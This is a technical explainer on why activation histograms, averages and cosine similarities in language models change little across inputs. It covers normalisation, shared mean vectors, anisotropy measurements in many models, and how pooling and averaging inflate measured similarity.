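# Why activation distributions in language models can barely change from one input to another

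## What does it mean for activations to barely change?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes every prediction from them. Summaries of these numbers, such as their histogram or average, are often almost the same for very different texts. For example, a cake recipe and a court ruling can produce nearly identical histograms even though the model predicts "sugar" as the next word after one and "appeal" after the other.

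An early statement of the puzzle is in Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a catalogue of simple measurements that the AI safety company published in 2023. Conjecture plotted the activation values of GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, near the start of the network and again ten layers in. Both histograms showed one smooth hump, close to a bell curve, with a few extreme outliers. The plots compare depths and not texts, but they raised the general question: how does a network keep specific information in numbers that look so thoroughly mixed? (Some readers objected that the tails are too heavy for a bell curve. That dispute concerns the shape of the hump, and the puzzle survives it.)

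"Barely change" has several meanings, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what activations are.

### From text to activation vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, using Meta's Llama models as its example. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector of n numbers, where n is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 in the 65-billion-parameter Llama. A stack of layers updates the numbers in each vector but not how many there are. So at any layer, each token has a vector of n numbers, called its activation vector.

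Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from every vector, each by a matrix multiplication. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each position and divides by a constant to get a score. A causal mask then adds minus infinity to the score of every later position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, with zero weight on later positions and positive weight on the rest. The block's output is the weighted sum of the values, so it depends only on the token itself and earlier tokens. The first token of a text has no earlier tokens, so at every layer its activation vector is the same in all texts that begin with that token.

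The other block, the MLP or feed-forward block, applies the same transformation to each token's vector separately, so it moves no information between tokens. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to map it into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to n numbers.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the vector after layer ℓ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out as

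x_ℓ = x₀ + Σₖ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ,

where x₀ is the starting vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. That holds for a component that depends on the text, and equally for one that a layer adds to every text alike.

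### Normalisation

In this design the blocks work from a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and there are two common recipes for the rescaling. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

Here μ is the average of the n coordinates of the vector x, σ is their standard deviation, and g and b are a gain and a bias that the model learns for each coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction:

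RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

With gains of one and biases of zero, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 2, 6) into about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) by subtracting 3 and dividing by 2.16. RMSNorm divides the same vector by 3.70 and returns about (0.27, 0.54, 1.62). The two formulas agree when μ is zero. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, show that in many networks the subtraction can be moved into the weights of earlier layers, so that replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm leaves the predictions exactly the same.

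Before applying its gain and bias, LayerNorm shifts and scales each token's vector so that its coordinates have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever the text. A histogram of these values therefore always has the same centre and width, and only its finer shape can vary. A match in centre and width between two texts is therefore no evidence about the texts. The centre and width of raw residual-stream values can differ between texts, so a reported similarity means little unless we know whether the researcher measured normalised or raw values.

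The word "mean" can also be confusing because it refers to two different quantities. LayerNorm's μ is a single number, the average over the coordinates of one token's vector. The shared mean is a vector, the average over many tokens taken coordinate by coordinate, and LayerNorm does not remove it. For example, if every token in a large body of text had a vector close to (5, 0, −5), μ would be about zero for each token and LayerNorm would subtract almost nothing, even though the shared mean would make up nearly all of every vector.

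### Same histogram, same average, same direction

The weakest of the claims that go under "barely change" is that the pooled histogram stays the same. To make a pooled histogram, one throws all the activation values at a layer into one heap, ignoring which coordinate each came from. Consider a model with three coordinates and two tokens with the vectors

(2, 0, −2) and (−2, 0, 2).

Both tokens' vectors contain one 2, one 0 and one −2, so their histograms are identical, but the vectors point in opposite directions. A layer that checks whether the first coordinate is positive would give opposite results for the two tokens. Three distinct values can be arranged into six vectors with the same histogram. For 768 distinct values, the number of such vectors has more than 1,800 digits.

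If the histogram of activation values doesn't change, the average of the values and the average of their squares don't either, so the typical length of the vectors stays the same. Their directions can still change. The histogram also depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that, normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. A suitable rotation turns (2, 0, −2) into (2.83, 0, 0), which has a very different histogram. Rotation doesn't change lengths or angles, which is a reason to prefer them as measurements.

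A different claim is that the average vector stays nearly the same, meaning that the mean of all token vectors in one text is close to the mean in another. This compares the texts coordinate by coordinate, but it gives little information about single tokens. Suppose one text has two tokens with vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and another has two tokens with vectors (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5). Both texts average to (1, 0, 0). Yet their histograms differ, since only the second contains a 5, and even within the first text the two token vectors are at right angles.

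Finally, the claim may be that individual vectors point in nearly the same direction, so that the angle between a token's vector from the recipe and one from the ruling is small. This doesn't guarantee equal histograms either, because (1, 2, 6) and (2, 4, 12) point the same way but share only the value 2. If the vectors' lengths also match, their averages and histograms will be similar too. But matching histograms alone don't show that the vectors are alike.

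### The shared mean and the deviation

All this becomes easier to handle if one splits each activation vector in two:

x = m + d

The vector m is the shared mean at that layer, computed over a large body of text, and d is the deviation, whatever is left for this particular token. By construction the deviations average to zero. The squared lengths then add up:

average of ‖x‖² = ‖m‖² + average of ‖d‖²

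The cross term 2m·d drops out because d averages to zero. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, use this identity both for whole collections of text and for single words. In the sixth layer of BERT, an older Google model, they compared all occurrences of "once" with all occurrences of "winked". The average squared length was 494.1 for "once" and 485.6 for "winked". For "winked", 404.5 of this came from the word's mean vector and 81.1 from variation between contexts. For "once", 239.9 came from the mean vector and 254.2 from variation. So you can't tell from the typical length of a word's vectors whether they are mostly constant or about half variable.

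The mean share expresses this split for a whole layer:

s = ‖m‖ / (typical length of x)

A mean share of 0 means that the vectors have no common component, and a mean share of 1 means that they are identical. If the mean share is s, the constant part accounts for roughly s² of the total squared length, because the squared lengths of the constant part and the deviations add. Tuomi (2026) measured this share in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*. It was between 0.33 and 0.44 from layer 2 to layer 28. Squaring those values gives 0.11 and 0.19, so deviations account for more than four fifths of the squared length. Over the same layers, the typical vector's length grew about fivefold, from 25.9 to 131.9, and the shared mean grew by nearly the same factor. Tuomi left out the first 16 positions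 of each document, where massive activations (extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens) can distort averages.

### Random-pair cosine

The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) uses the average cosine over randomly chosen pairs of words as a baseline for the whole space. A baseline is needed because a high cosine doesn't by itself show that context has little effect. In Ethayarajh's hypothetical example, a word's vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, so the word varies more with context than unrelated words differ from each other.

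For vectors spread evenly in all directions, the average cosine between random pairs is zero, and in high dimensions single pairs rarely stray far from it. The standard deviation is 1/√n, or about 0.036 for 768 coordinates, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be about eight standard deviations from zero. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey and colleagues (2024) plotted this baseline for increasing n and found that the average cosines in real transformers were far outside it. This tendency of vectors to share a direction is called anisotropy.

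Random-pair cosine and mean share turn out to be almost the same measurement. Take two tokens with vectors m + d₁ and m + d₂. Their dot product is

‖m‖² + m·d₁ + m·d₂ + d₁·d₂

If the deviations are independent, the last three terms average to zero and ‖m‖² remains. Dividing by the squared typical length gives

expected cosine ≈ s²

The result is approximate because lengths vary from token to token. (It becomes exact if one first scales every vector to length one and takes the mean of those.)

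In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) measured both quantities at every layer of three models trained on code, using 10,000 random pairs per layer. As a check, the third column below shows the squares of their mean shares.

| Model | Mean share | Mean share squared | Random-pair cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
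| CodeLlama-7B | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.84–0.95 |

The fit is close, but the ranges run over layers, so this compares their end points rather than the values layer by layer. The values are much higher than Tuomi's for Phi-2. The models and texts differ, and Diera and colleagues averaged the token vectors within each program before comparing, which by itself tends to raise the mean share.

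A high random-pair cosine is thus mainly evidence of a large shared mean. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) point out in *IsoScore* that subtracting the mean brings the measure down to about zero, however unevenly the remaining vectors are spread. They conclude that it does not measure isotropy in the strict sense, which concerns how variance spreads over the dimensions. The shared mean can also lie in just a few coordinates. The vectors (10, 1, −1) and (10, −1, 1) have a cosine of 0.96, all of it due to the first coordinate, and removing that coordinate changes the cosine to −1. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate and found that a handful of coordinates dominate it in real models.

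The same algebra gives a sense of how much a high cosine can conceal. Let r be the cosine between two deviations. For vectors of typical length, and neglecting the small cross terms,

cosine ≈ s² + (1 − s²) · r

With a mean share of 0.95, two tokens with unrelated deviations (r = 0) still have a cosine of 0.90. Even exactly opposite deviations would give about 0.81. In its final step, the model normalises the activation and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one score for each possible next token. Apart from the scaling, m adds the same pattern of scores for every input, so what makes "sugar" score highest in one text and "appeal" in the other must come from d.

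### Four candidate explanations

There are four proposed explanations for why the summary statistics change so little. The first is that pooling coordinates or averaging over tokens removes differences that are present in the individual vectors. The second is that the system adds special tokens, such as start markers and chat-template markers, to every input, and their extreme activation values could dominate the statistics. The third is that the activations themselves are similar because they share a large mean vector across all inputs. The fourth is that activations depend more on style (language, script, tone, format) than on subject, so texts on unrelated subjects look alike if their style is the same.

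## How little do activations change, and in which models?

The similarity that the four explanations address is much stronger in some models than in others. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, two activation vectors picked at random can point in almost the same direction, while in Meta's Llama-2 they are much less alike. Published measurements also use different inputs, layers and statistics, so results that seem to conflict are often measurements of different things.

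### Early measurements on BERT, ELMo and GPT-2

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh measured random-pair cosine in the 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2, and in ELMo, an older two-layer network that isn't a transformer. The inputs were sentences from the 2012 to 2016 SemEval contests on sentence similarity. For each layer, Ethayarajh drew 1,000 word occurrences at random.

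In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher averages in later layers, though BERT's last layer was well below its second-to-last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its spelling without using the context, had an average near zero.

These figures come from comparing the vectors of single words, so they support the claim about direction. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a mean vector about 0.77 times as long as a typical word's vector, so deviations from the mean account for about 40% of the squared length. In GPT-2's last layer, deviations account for almost none of it.

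Yet context also mattered most in the last layer. Ethayarajh measured how similar a word's vectors were across different sentences and subtracted the random-pair baseline. This corrected similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer, where two occurrences of "dog" in different sentences were hardly more alike than two random words.

### The shape of the histogram

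Conjecture gave a reason to expect the near bell curve that it saw in GPT-2's pooled histograms. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions tends towards a bell curve, and each value in the residual stream is a sum of very many contributions. One reader replied that in unpublished work the tails had been heavier than that, and proposed the logistic distribution instead. Its density is

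f(x) = e^(−x/s) / (s · (1 + e^(−x/s))²)

where s sets the width. Near the centre this looks much like a bell curve. Far out it shrinks like e^(−x/s), whereas the bell curve shrinks like e^(−x²/2σ²), which is far quicker. If both curves have the same standard deviation, values more than four standard deviations out are about 22 times as common under the logistic. In GPT-2 Medium, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates, that would mean one or two such values per token instead of one in every fifteen tokens or so.

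Distributions have been fitted to activations from six models: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, and Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The test texts cover ten subjects, each in twelve styles, tones or languages, with 200 sentences per combination. In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution or a close relative fits the pooled values best in 85% of cases. In the GPT-2 models, the tails are often heavier than the logistic's, and Student's t-distribution with few degrees of freedom fits best in 37% of cases. The last layer of the smallest Pythia model is an exception, with a distribution that has two almost perfectly symmetrical humps.

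These fits cover each kind of text separately, so they are better evidence about the effect of the input than Conjecture's plots, which compare depths. They only loosely support the claim about histograms, because two texts can both be best fitted by logistic curves but have histograms with different centres and widths. The histograms also have small secondary peaks on both sides of the main hump, which are more distinct for Japanese sentences than for the others, most clearly in the early layers.

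Conjecture looked at the first 64 coordinates of the first 64 tokens of a text at each layer of GPT-2 Small. Two coordinates had extreme values, one strongly positive and one strongly negative, and they were the same two across tokens and layers. These outlier dimensions add only a few points to the tails of a pooled histogram, but they can dominate the cosine similarity between two activations. Setting the outliers to zero made GPT-2's predictions much worse.

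### Random-pair cosine in newer models

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) measured average cosines between token vectors. For the four sizes of GPT-2, it compared all pairs of token vectors from 44 short texts in a reconstruction of the model's training data. For larger models, it used the first 100 tokens of 50 web texts. GPT-2 had a clear shared direction in the residual stream at every layer, although in the two largest versions it was weak at first and grew over the first few layers. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, also had a strong shared direction. In Llama-2 it was much weaker but still present.

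They also found that the attention blocks' additions to the residual stream in GPT-2 had lower average cosines than the residual stream itself. We would expect this if each layer adds a modest constant part and these parts accumulate in the residual stream, but the measurement doesn't prove that explanation.

The same paper has a rare test of the claim about averages. Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories each in fantasy, science fiction and sport. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activation vectors over each genre at layer 29 and ranked the model's vocabulary by how well each word matched the average. The top five words were the same for all three genres, in the same order: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense", "fateful". When they subtracted the average over general training text before ranking the words, the lists differed. "Enchanted" came first for fantasy,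 "humankind" for science fiction and a fragment of "exhilarating" for sport. The test is coarse, since a ranking can stay the same while the vector moves a little. Still, it's good evidence that the average vectors for different subjects are close together, and that subtracting what they share leaves informative differences.

The widest survey is *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026), which covers 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. It ran the models on 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages, and measured the average cosine over 5,000 random pairs of activation vectors. The table gives this average for six of the models, at the layer where the representations of the ten languages overlap most. The last column shows how many directions it takes to capture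 98% of the variance at that layer.

| Model | Random-pair cosine | Coordinates | Directions for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 1,024 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 4,096 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 4,096 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 2,048 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 4,096 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2,048 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but the variance of their deviations is spread over thousands of directions in OPT, while nearly all of it lies in two directions in Qwen3. The method always keeps at least two directions, so the true number for Qwen3 might be one. A few tokens with enormous vectors could concentrate the variance this way and barely affect the average cosine, because variance depends on squared lengths while the average cosine gives every pair equal weight.

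A model with a high cosine can still perform well. Holmström and colleagues also trained each model on tasks in English and tested it in other languages. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, which are among the models with the highest cosines, did best.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports a much lower average cosine, around 0.2, between the last activation vectors of different prompts in a Llama model and a Mistral model. In a Pythia model, the average was around 0.8. The Llama result agrees with the weak shared direction that Jorgensen and colleagues found in Llama-2.

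This seems to conflict with the cosines of 0.74 to 0.97 that Diera and colleagues measured in CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama-2. But they compared averages over whole programs, which tends to raise the cosine. Their inputs were also narrower, consisting of the shortest working solution to each competitive programming problem in each language. Extra training on code may also have changed the model. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows that a single cosine can't describe a model unless we also know which vectors were compared.

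### Languages with little training data

Even within one model and layer, the average cosine can depend on the text. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, ran sentences in 30 languages through nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For each language and layer, they averaged the cosine over 1,000 random pairs of tokens from that language. They used each language's share of a large collection of web text as a proxy for its amount of training data.

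In the Llama and Qwen models, languages with less data had higher cosines at most depths, meaning their vectors were less spread out. Wolof and Lingala are among the languages with the least text, and Spanish and English are among those with the most. The rank correlation between data and cosine was −0.93 halfway through Llama 3.1 8B and −0.95 in its last layer, where −1 would mean that the ranking by cosine exactly reverses the ranking by data.

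The correlation is less consistent in Gemma. It was +0.80 a quarter of the way through Gemma 3 4B, the reverse of the usual pattern, and −0.75 by the middle. Amharic was also an exception, because its amount of data didn't predict its cosines. It was the only one of the 30 languages not in Latin script, and Meyer and Buys attribute its unusual position to the fact that it shares no tokens with the others.

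In these results, the vectors within each language share a direction, but the strength of this alignment varies by language, which limits the claim that activations "barely change".

Meyer and Buys also tried to remove the shared direction. They trained the nine models further on ten African languages, with and without a penalty on high cosines in the last layer. With the penalty, the last-layer cosine of Qwen3 8B fell by 0.69 on average. An average over many random pairs can't be much below zero, so the cosine must have started at about 0.69 or higher. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell by only 0.20. The penalty had little effect on ability. Qwen3 8B averaged 25.3% on a set of African-language benchmarks with the penalty and 25.2% without it. Both scores are low, so this is weak evidence about the model's ability in English. But it does suggest that the model doesn't need a high last-layer cosine to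 perform as it does on these tasks.

### Mamba: 0.9999 or 0.453

The most extreme figure comes from a model that isn't a transformer. Mamba has no attention blocks. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, called its state, which it updates by

h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + B_t · u_t

where h_t is the state after token t, u_t is the input at that step, and the matrices A_t and B_t depend on the input. A further matrix turns the state into an output for each token. Since the final state has taken in the whole text, it's natural to try it as a summary of a sentence.

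In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) ran ten sentences on unrelated topics, including cats, quantum mechanics, stock markets and pizza, through a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba (Mamba-130M) and compared the final states. The mean cosine between pairs was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. The first three values of the state were −0.0024, 0.0045 and −0.0032 for a sentence about a cat, and −0.0024, 0.0045 and −0.0033 for one about quantum entanglement. When they instead averaged the model's outputs over all the tokens of each of the same sentences, the mean cosine was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees, and the cosine varied widely from pair to pair.

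Both numbers concern the direction of one vector per sentence. Taken at face value, they mean that the same texts in the same model can look identical or quite different, depending on which internal vectors one reads.

The contrast nearly disappears in Wagh and Singh's larger sample, 1,500 pairs of sentences from STS-B, a benchmark for judging similarity of meaning. There the averaged outputs had a mean cosine of 0.9966, compared with 0.9992 for the final states. STS-B often pairs sentences that resemble each other, which may account for some of the gap between 0.453 and 0.9966. But Wagh and Singh conclude from the ten sentences that the problem lies in the raw state and not in the model as a whole, and the larger sample doesn't support that. The output at a single late token, read without averaging, had a cosine of 0.9999 as well.

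The near-identical states still carry some information about the input. Wagh and Singh trained a small classifier to judge the sentiment of film reviews from the final state, and it reached 79.0% accuracy, against 84.4% from the averaged outputs. It couldn't have done that if the states were constant. The numbers in the state are only a few thousandths, so a change in the fourth decimal place can be a difference of several per cent. But when they trained the same kind of classifier to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, it put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. They trained each classifier only once.

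Wagh and Singh also tried to make the vectors more varied by removing half of the part of each update that pointed along the existing state. The mean cosine on STS-B stayed at 0.9999. They suspect that the trained weights push every update in roughly the same direction, but they haven't tested this directly.

### GPT-OSS-120B and the input vectors

All the measurements so far come from running text through a model. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) instead examines the lookup tables that hold each token's starting vector in six recent models, so a rare token counts as much as a common one. Below, the mean share is approximated as the square root of the cosine, as in the previous section.

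| Model | Length of mean vector | Random-pair cosine | Implied mean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has by far the longest mean vector. Shravan describes it as about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, leaving SmolLM2 aside. But the length of the mean depends on the scale of the vectors: multiplying every vector by 60 would make the mean 60 times as long without changing any angle. GPT-OSS is unremarkable by cosine, and SmolLM2, the smallest of the six, has the strongest shared direction. For GPT-OSS to have a mean of length 22 and a cosine of 0.05, its vectors must either be about 100 long on average or include some that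 are far longer than the rest. GPT-OSS therefore stands out for the length of its vectors, which isn't evidence for any of the three claims about sameness.

### Where the effect is weak or absent

The effect isn't universal. In Llama-2, Phi-2, and the Llama and Mistral models with cosines near 0.2, unrelated vectors share a component, but most of their squared length comes from parts that vary. The histogram may still look the same from text to text in these models, though a large shared mean would explain little of that similarity.

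The strength of the effect also varies with depth, in a pattern that differs between model families. Holmström and colleagues found that in BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 it rises quickly after the input, reaches a long plateau, then drops sharply in the last two layers. XGLM-4.5B dips to 0.57 partway through, unlike the other XGLM models. Meyer and Buys saw high values through most of Gemma 3 and a steep fall at the end. In all four sizes of GPT-2, the values rise in the final layers instead.

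For Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports a spike at the second layer, a fall, a stable middle and, in most versions, another rise towards the end. The curve in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* is nearly flat, but that paper compares one vector per prompt and leaves out the last layer. Other researchers had found that cosines in Llama rise with depth, but they compared tokens within the same prompt, which draw on the same words through attention.

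Some of the disagreement about last layers may come from software. The widely used Transformers library typically returns the last layer's vectors after the model's final normalisation, but the other layers' vectors before it. The normalisation's learned gains can stretch or shrink the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, so a jump at the last layer may come from the normalisation rather than the layer itself.

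As Qwen3's layers process the text, they probably add most of the direction that activations share. Random entries in Qwen3-32B's embedding table have an average cosine similarity of 0.02, while the average for activations in the middle layers of the smaller Qwen3-8B reaches 0.99. The two measurements also differ in model size and in how they weight common tokens, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

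## How much of the sameness comes from the way it is measured?

Researchers usually normalise, pool or average activations before they compare texts. Each step makes the results more alike, and would even with random numbers. So before looking for a cause inside the model, we should work out how much similarity the measurement produces by itself.

### Normalisation

Because LayerNorm fixes each vector's mean and variance before its gain and bias, it also fixes the vector's length. Subtracting the mean μ makes the vector perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and the length of what remains is

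√(Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²) = √n · σ

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that dividing a mean-centered vector by its standard deviation σ always gives it a length of √n, where n is the number of coordinates. With 768 coordinates, the length is about 27.7 for any input text.

In practice the length is slightly shorter, because the software adds a small constant ε to the variance σ² to avoid dividing by zero. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) gives the output's variance as σ²/(σ² + ε). If ε is 0.00001, a common setting, the output variance is 0.99999 for a vector with σ = 1 and 0.91 for one with σ = 0.01. So even a visible difference in variance may only mean that one text had very small raw activations.

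RMSNorm also fixes the length at √n but leaves the mean free. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard. Leaving the mean free seems to make little difference. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models. On average, the residual-stream vectors were already perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and so had zero mean, even in the two Llama models, which use RMSNorm. Normalisation reduced the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths by a factor of 10 to 100, and the learned gain and bias changed the lengths only slightly.

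Normalisation fixes only the mean and length of a vector of 768 numbers, so it can't make unrelated vectors point the same way. But if the vectors already share a direction, it can make their components along that direction vary less. Tuomi measured how much the component along the shared mean varied between tokens in Phi-2, first with each vector divided by its own σ, then with every vector divided by the same average σ. The variance was 85%, 77% and 66% lower at layers 8, 16 and 24 when each vector was divided by its own σ.

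### Pooling over coordinates

A pooled histogram is the average of the histograms of all n coordinates. If a new text completely changed 40 coordinates out of 4,096 and left the others unchanged, only about 1% of the values in the pooled histogram would change.

Even if every coordinate changes, the shape of the distribution may stay the same. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured the kurtosis of activations in a model with 1,280 coordinates. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values' distance from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with heavier tails. In the residual stream it was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied one random rotation to all the vectors.

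A random rotation turns a vector x to point in a random direction, and in a high-dimensional space the coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a bell curve. The histogram of the rotated vector is therefore close to a bell curve with mean 0 and variance ‖x‖²/n, where n is the number of coordinates. It depends on the vector's length and hardly at all on its original direction. If normalisation has already fixed the length, the histogram will be almost the same for every kind of text.

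Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained a model with a built-in random rotation, which kept the kurtosis of its residual stream at almost exactly 3. The model predicted text essentially as well as the original, so a model can work normally even when the histogram of its residual stream has almost no distinctive shape.

Ordinary models have no such rotation, and their histograms retain some information. *Activation Magnitudes Matter On Their Own*, a follow-up to the curve fitting on GPT-2 and Pythia models, uses pooled values to predict properties of the input text. The predictions were better when based only on values from the small secondary peaks in the tails. Looking at one direction at a time should reveal more. A reader of Conjecture's catalogue reported that the values along some directions have two humps or a strong skew, which a pooled histogram would hide.

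### Averaging over tokens

Averaging can have a much larger effect. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) derives the size of this effect for the common practice of averaging each text's token vectors and comparing the averages by cosine similarity.

Each token's vector is the sum of a shared mean m and a deviation d. Averaging the vectors of N tokens leaves m unchanged, but the deviations point in different directions and partly cancel. If the deviations are independent and have an average squared length of D², their average has an expected squared length of D²/N.

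Now take two texts with N₁ and N₂ tokens. As with single tokens, the expected dot product is ‖m‖². Dividing by the lengths of the two averages gives

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/N₁) · (1 + ρ/N₂)), where ρ = D² / ‖m‖²

In terms of the mean share s, ρ is (1 − s²)/s². For a mean share of 0.4, which is within the range that Tuomi found in Phi-2, ρ is 0.84/0.16 = 5.25. The expected cosines are then:

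| Tokens averaged in each text | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 |

The angle between the two vectors shrinks from about 81 degrees for single tokens to 18 degrees for averages of 100, although the tokens are no more alike. Averaging raises the cosine most when the mean share is between 0 and 1, away from both ends. With no shared mean, the expected cosine would be zero at every length, and with a mean share near 1, single tokens would already have a cosine near 1, so averaging could add little.

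Mitra and Kumar tested the formula on random vectors, without any model. They generated 200 pairs of sets of 4,096-dimensional vectors, with a mean share of only about 0.15. One set in each pair had 100 vectors and the other had between 100 and 333. The cosines followed the formula, which gives 0.71 for two sets of 100 and 0.79 for sets of 100 and 333.

They then tested code models, which earlier studies had described as representing other programming languages in a Python-like way. They used 164 problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they took Python's average similarity to the other languages and subtracted the others' average similarity to one another. In four models, the ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this difference across problems. Adding syntax tree depth and the fraction of shared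 tokens explained at most one percentage point more.

Mitra and Kumar say that Python's short programs inflate its similarity to other languages. Their formula implies the opposite, since shorter texts have lower expected cosines. The data fit the formula, because Python looked closer to the other languages on problems where the solutions had more equal lengths. So length does confound the comparison, but it doesn't explain why Python would look close to the other languages.

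The effect was weaker in ordinary language. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, caption length explained less than 1% with averaging over tokens. The paper attributes this to CLIP's weak shared direction, which it says makes ρ small. But a weak shared direction makes ρ large, so the CLIP result doesn't provide the confirmation the paper claims.

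### Comparisons that don't depend on length

As an alternative, Mitra and Kumar recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares tokens without averaging them. One finds tokens that appear in both texts, and puts their vectors in the rows of two matrices, X for the first text and Y for the second. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. CKA is 1 if the dot products between tokens follow the same pattern in both texts. In CodeLlama-7B, replacing cosine with CKA cut the variation explained by length and the two other factors from 72% to 13%. The coefficient for the length ratio went from +0.86 to −0.37. In Mistral-7B, length explained less than 1% of the variation in CKA.

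The shared mean pushes CKA towards 1 unless one first subtracts each matrix's average row. Mitra and Kumar say in one place that shifting all the vectors doesn't affect CKA, and in another that it does.

CKA can also be close to 1 for unrelated vectors when there are few tokens and many coordinates. In 4,096 dimensions, 100 independent random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Two such sets have almost the same pattern of dot products, and their CKA is about 0.98. So the average of 0.9997 that Mitra and Kumar report for English and French in Mistral-7B isn't evidence that the model represents the two languages alike without a comparison with mismatched sentences.

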